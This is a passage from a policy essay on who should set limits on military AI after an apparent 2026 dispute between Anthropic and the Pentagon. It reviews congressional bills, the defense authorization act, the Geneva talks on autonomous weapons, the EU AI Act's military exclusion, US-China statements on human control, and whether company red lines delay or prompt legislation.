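A week before Hegseth's deadline, Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, argued that the underlying problem was that the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating at all. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, accepted that Anthropic may attach conditions to its product and that the Pentagon may buy from another company, but objected that the rules for military AI then depend on who happens to run the company and the Pentagon. He predicted that if Anthropic held firm, the government would get an unrestricted model from another company. He wrote that "only legislation creates constraints that survive a change of AI supplier" or a change of president.

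He asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine that, under a different administration in 2029, xAI refused to let its model help with asylum claims or civil rights enforcement. Many of those readers would want the president to be free to drop xAI.

Rozenshtein does not assume that Congress would adopt Anthropic's limits. He thinks AI analysis of public information might be what intelligence agencies need to find real threats, and that autonomous weapons might sometimes reduce casualties. Congress could regulate the military as a buyer, by specifying which systems it may purchase and on what conditions. It could also regulate the companies that sell those systems, by specifying what they must build in or leave out. This would allow Congress to prohibit a developer's safeguards as well as require them.

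The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wants Congress to write both limits into law. In the institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), its founder praises Anthropic and OpenAI for their red lines but says that people's safety and rights must not depend on a company's internal policy. Tegmark also wants a worldwide ban on fully autonomous weapons. He would oppose these weapons even if the models improved, because he expects effective ones to speed up escalation and spread cheaply to terrorists and hostile states.

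Castro, of the technology policy think tank ITIF, would leave the final say over lawful uses to the Pentagon. He wants Congress to clarify the legal boundaries and the Pentagon to publish detailed doctrine on human control and auditing, with safeguards inside the model as a backup. He warns that companies and officials will treat limits as negotiable if contract pressure can remove them. That is a good reason to prefer statutes, but it is also a reason to doubt the doctrine he recommends, because a new defense secretary could rewrite it.

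The libertarian Cato Institute wants to restrain the government without restricting the technology. It proposes barring agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and limiting what the government may do with data it already holds. Its model is a 2002 law on official statistics, which prohibits agencies from disclosing data collected for statistical purposes in identifiable form unless the person consents. On weapons, it favours a narrow rule covering only the decision to use lethal force, so that the military could still use AI in logistics, maintenance and security alerts.

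All four proposals would be hard to enact, because a limit on the current administration needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. A statute would last longer than a contract, but it would still have to be enforced, and the executive's lawyers would be the first to interpret it, as they were with the bulk collection of phone records.

### Bills in Congress and the defense act

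In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation, and from using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or launch nuclear weapons. The bill covers both of Anthropic's exceptions and would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. Whoever applied it would still have to decide what counts as "mass", and whether an officer who approves a whole swarm has authorised each attack.

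The bills on purchased data, such as the Government Surveillance Reform Act, restrict what agencies may buy and mostly do not mention AI, so they would also cover an agency that analysed the records with ordinary software.

Congress had enacted none of these bills by December 8. Any it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

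The yearly defense act offers a better chance, since Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for fiscal year 2027. The text draws on the version the committee approved in June and the one the House passed in July. The act still needed final votes and the president's signature, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled all their differences.

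Much of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is meant to get more autonomous systems into service. Its titles on procurement and research include standards for autonomous defenses against small drones, autonomy requirements for crewless ships, and a plan for reconnaissance units built around drones. No section heading in those two titles mentions a ban on autonomous weapons or a duty to have a person approve each attack. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA*, a one-page summary, lists autonomous systems among the technologies the act will accelerate.

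These provisions do not rule out a limit like Anthropic's. Anthropic offered an exception for shooting down drones, among other uses, and Congress could set standards for that while requiring a human decision before attacks on people. Congress has already protected the human role in nuclear launches. The Cato Institute points to language in the 2025 defense act that was meant to preserve "meaningful human control" over them. Agreement was easier there because the Pentagon had promised the same thing in 2022.

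### The Geneva talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties add rules on particular weapons through separate protocols. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

The talks began in 2014. In 2023 the parties told a group of experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair produced a text and revised it from session to session. By September 2025, 42 countries considered it a good enough basis for negotiating, and a year later more than 70 did.

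In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed moving on to negotiations. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan for 25 days of sessions in 2027 that would produce a draft protocol the same year. The decision fell to the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16.

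The conference weakened the proposal one phrase at a time. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft called for the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

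Løvold publishes with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news reports describe the same result. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and that states will decide only then whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

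The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the Red Cross regretted it. The experts now have to write an instrument and not just a list of elements, which is some progress. However, the countries that objected to the word "negotiate" can also block a binding protocol in 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that the UN secretary-general had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

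Opponents of a treaty have a better argument than the procedural ones Russia used, which is that a state that obeyed a ban could not easily check whether its enemies did too. An inspector can count missiles, but cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it will attack without an operator, because that may depend on a software setting that its owner can change in minutes. Supporters can reply that the law of war already depends on rules that are hard to verify, such as the duty to take precautions before an attack, and that states still benefit from them.

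Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and would then need only their own consent. However, the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind the Pentagon unless the United States joined it.

### The EU's exclusion and the US-China statements

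The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore covers a bank's use of a general-purpose model to assess loans, but not an army's use of the same model to rank targets. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the act's preamble describes international law as the better framework for lethal force. This leaves military AI to national governments and to international law, which the Geneva talks have so far failed to extend.

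The United States and China have gone further in spoken statements than in writing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The results include a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but no commitment on human control of weapons.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. In public, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent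 says* (2026). He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

Those phrases describe very different rules. A drone that selects and destroys a truck has made a military decision, but few people would call that a major operation. A rule covering all military decisions would require both countries to give up most fully autonomous weapons, while a rule covering only major operations would let a general order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines.

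A written text would have had to settle the difference, but Voice of America reported in November that none of the statements released after the talks contained the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement gives a supplier or a court nothing to enforce, but it may still be useful in American politics, because a senator who proposes a human-control rule can now quote the president's Treasury secretary in support.

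### How fast rules and models change

The protocol on blinding lasers is the usual example of a law adopted in time. Sweden raised the idea in 1986, and states adopted the protocol in October 1995, under the same convention and consensus rule as the Geneva talks. By then a Chinese company was offering such a weapon for sale and the US Army was developing one, but no army had used them widely.

The protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, not other military lasers that cause blindness by accident. Armies could therefore keep their laser rangefinders and the lasers that guide bombs, so they gave up little by agreeing. They would give up much more under a ban on autonomous weapons, because they already use these weapons and want more of them.

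| Rule | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on blinding lasers | Proposed in 1986 | Adopted in October 1995; the United States accepted it in January 2009 | 9 years to a text, about 23 to US consent |
| Directive 3000.09 | Issued in November 2012 | Revised in January 2023 | 10 years and 2 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposed in April 2021 | In force in August 2024, without military uses | 3 years and 4 months |
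| UN talks on autonomous weapons | First meeting in May 2014 | Drafting until the end of 2028 | More than 14 years |

AI developers replace their models far more often than the Pentagon revises its directive. ChatGPT had been available for eight weeks when the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by November 2026 it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

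METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimated in March 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length would grow roughly a hundredfold between the directive's revision and December 2026, and another elevenfold during the experts' two years of drafting in Geneva. These figures don't measure how good an autonomous weapon would be, but they suggest that the models in use when the experts finish their text will be a different generation from those in use when they started.

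The speed of technical change, which Brazil's ambassador raised with reporters in Geneva ("Technology is moving faster than diplomacy"), matters only for rules that depend on what the technology can do. The laser protocol has not needed an update for better lasers because its drafters defined the banned weapons by their purpose and the injury they cause. A rule that a person must decide on each attack would mean the same for GPT-4 as for any later model. A rule that set a required accuracy or named large language models might be out of date before it took effect.

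### Ways to keep a rule current

Legislators can set a date for reviewing a rule, much as Trump ordered yearly reviews of Directive 3000.09. They can easily agree to a review because it commits nobody to a result, but officials can miss the date or use the review to loosen the rule. A review offers more protection if the old rule stays in force until Congress has seen the proposed new one.

Expiry clauses put more pressure on legislators, but their effect depends on whether a permission or a ban expires. Section 702 permitted the government to collect intelligence, so the government began to lose that power when Congress failed to renew the section in June. If Congress passed a three-year ban on autonomous weapons and then failed to renew it, the Pentagon would gain a power without anyone voting for it. Someone who fears a particular military use of AI should therefore want permanent bans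 and temporary permissions. Temporary bans can last if Congress keeps renewing them, and it often does. The House of Representatives text for 2027, for example, extends a prohibition on retiring F-22 fighters.

Reporting duties, such as those Congress already imposes for autonomous weapons, add little burden and can reveal that a rule has become outdated, but they do not prevent anything by themselves.

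Legislators can also let a regulator adjust the details. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and it can change that number without a new law. Delegation suits technical thresholds like this one but works less well for limits on the military, because the regulator would probably belong to the executive branch it was supposed to limit. A president can also quickly disable an independent body, as Trump did by dismissing members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

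Defining a rule by its effect, as the Cato Institute recommends for data, avoids much of this maintenance. Congress could forbid agencies to build profiles of Americans from purchased records without a warrant, whether they do it by hand, with a spreadsheet or with an AI model. The risk is that such rules will be too vague. Directive 3000.09 is also neutral about technology when it calls for "appropriate" human judgment, and it has lasted well partly because it leaves so much undecided.

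A statute could combine several of these devices. Congress might permanently require a human decision before any attack on people, but exempt the interception of missiles and drones in flight. As the technology improved, the Pentagon could add exemptions, say for attacks on warships in the open ocean, if independent tests showed that the weapon made no more mistakes than trained crews. Each new exemption would expire after two years unless Congress renewed it.

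### Red lines as temporary cover

If law takes a decade and models change within months, a developer's refusal might fill the gap until a law passes. Tegmark wants companies to hold their red lines and lawmakers to codify them. Amodei's complaint that the law has not caught up with AI also implies that the surveillance limit would matter less once it had. A red line understood as temporary is easier to reconcile with democratic authority, because the company leaves the final decision to Congress.

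A developer's red line leaves large gaps in protection until a law is passed. One company's refusal does not stop a government from turning to other suppliers, and the company may drop its red line before there is a law, as Google did with its promise not to build AI for weapons. If a company keeps a red line only while it can bear the consequences, it may give way just when military demand for the prohibited use is strongest, which is also when the public would most need protection.

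Critics also object that red lines let legislators wait, because members of Congress feel less pressure to deal with a difficult subject if voters believe that AI companies will refuse the worst uses. The events of 2026 give this some support. Anthropic's restrictions applied to military work for about two years with little public attention, and Congress passed no law on either use. Slotkin introduced her bill only after the Pentagon had punished Anthropic and signed with OpenAI.

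But Anthropic's refusal also brought the question to Congress. Red lines may well let Congress delay when they stay quiet and prompt bills when they are disputed in public. One case cannot establish either effect, and Congress had also failed for years to regulate data purchases when no AI company was refusing to help with them.

A developer can reduce the risk of delay by being open about how little its refusal covers. It could publish the uses it declines, say plainly that other companies may accept them, and give Congress the technical evidence behind its concerns. It could also promise to reconsider its surveillance limit once Congress votes on the bulk analysis of purchased records.
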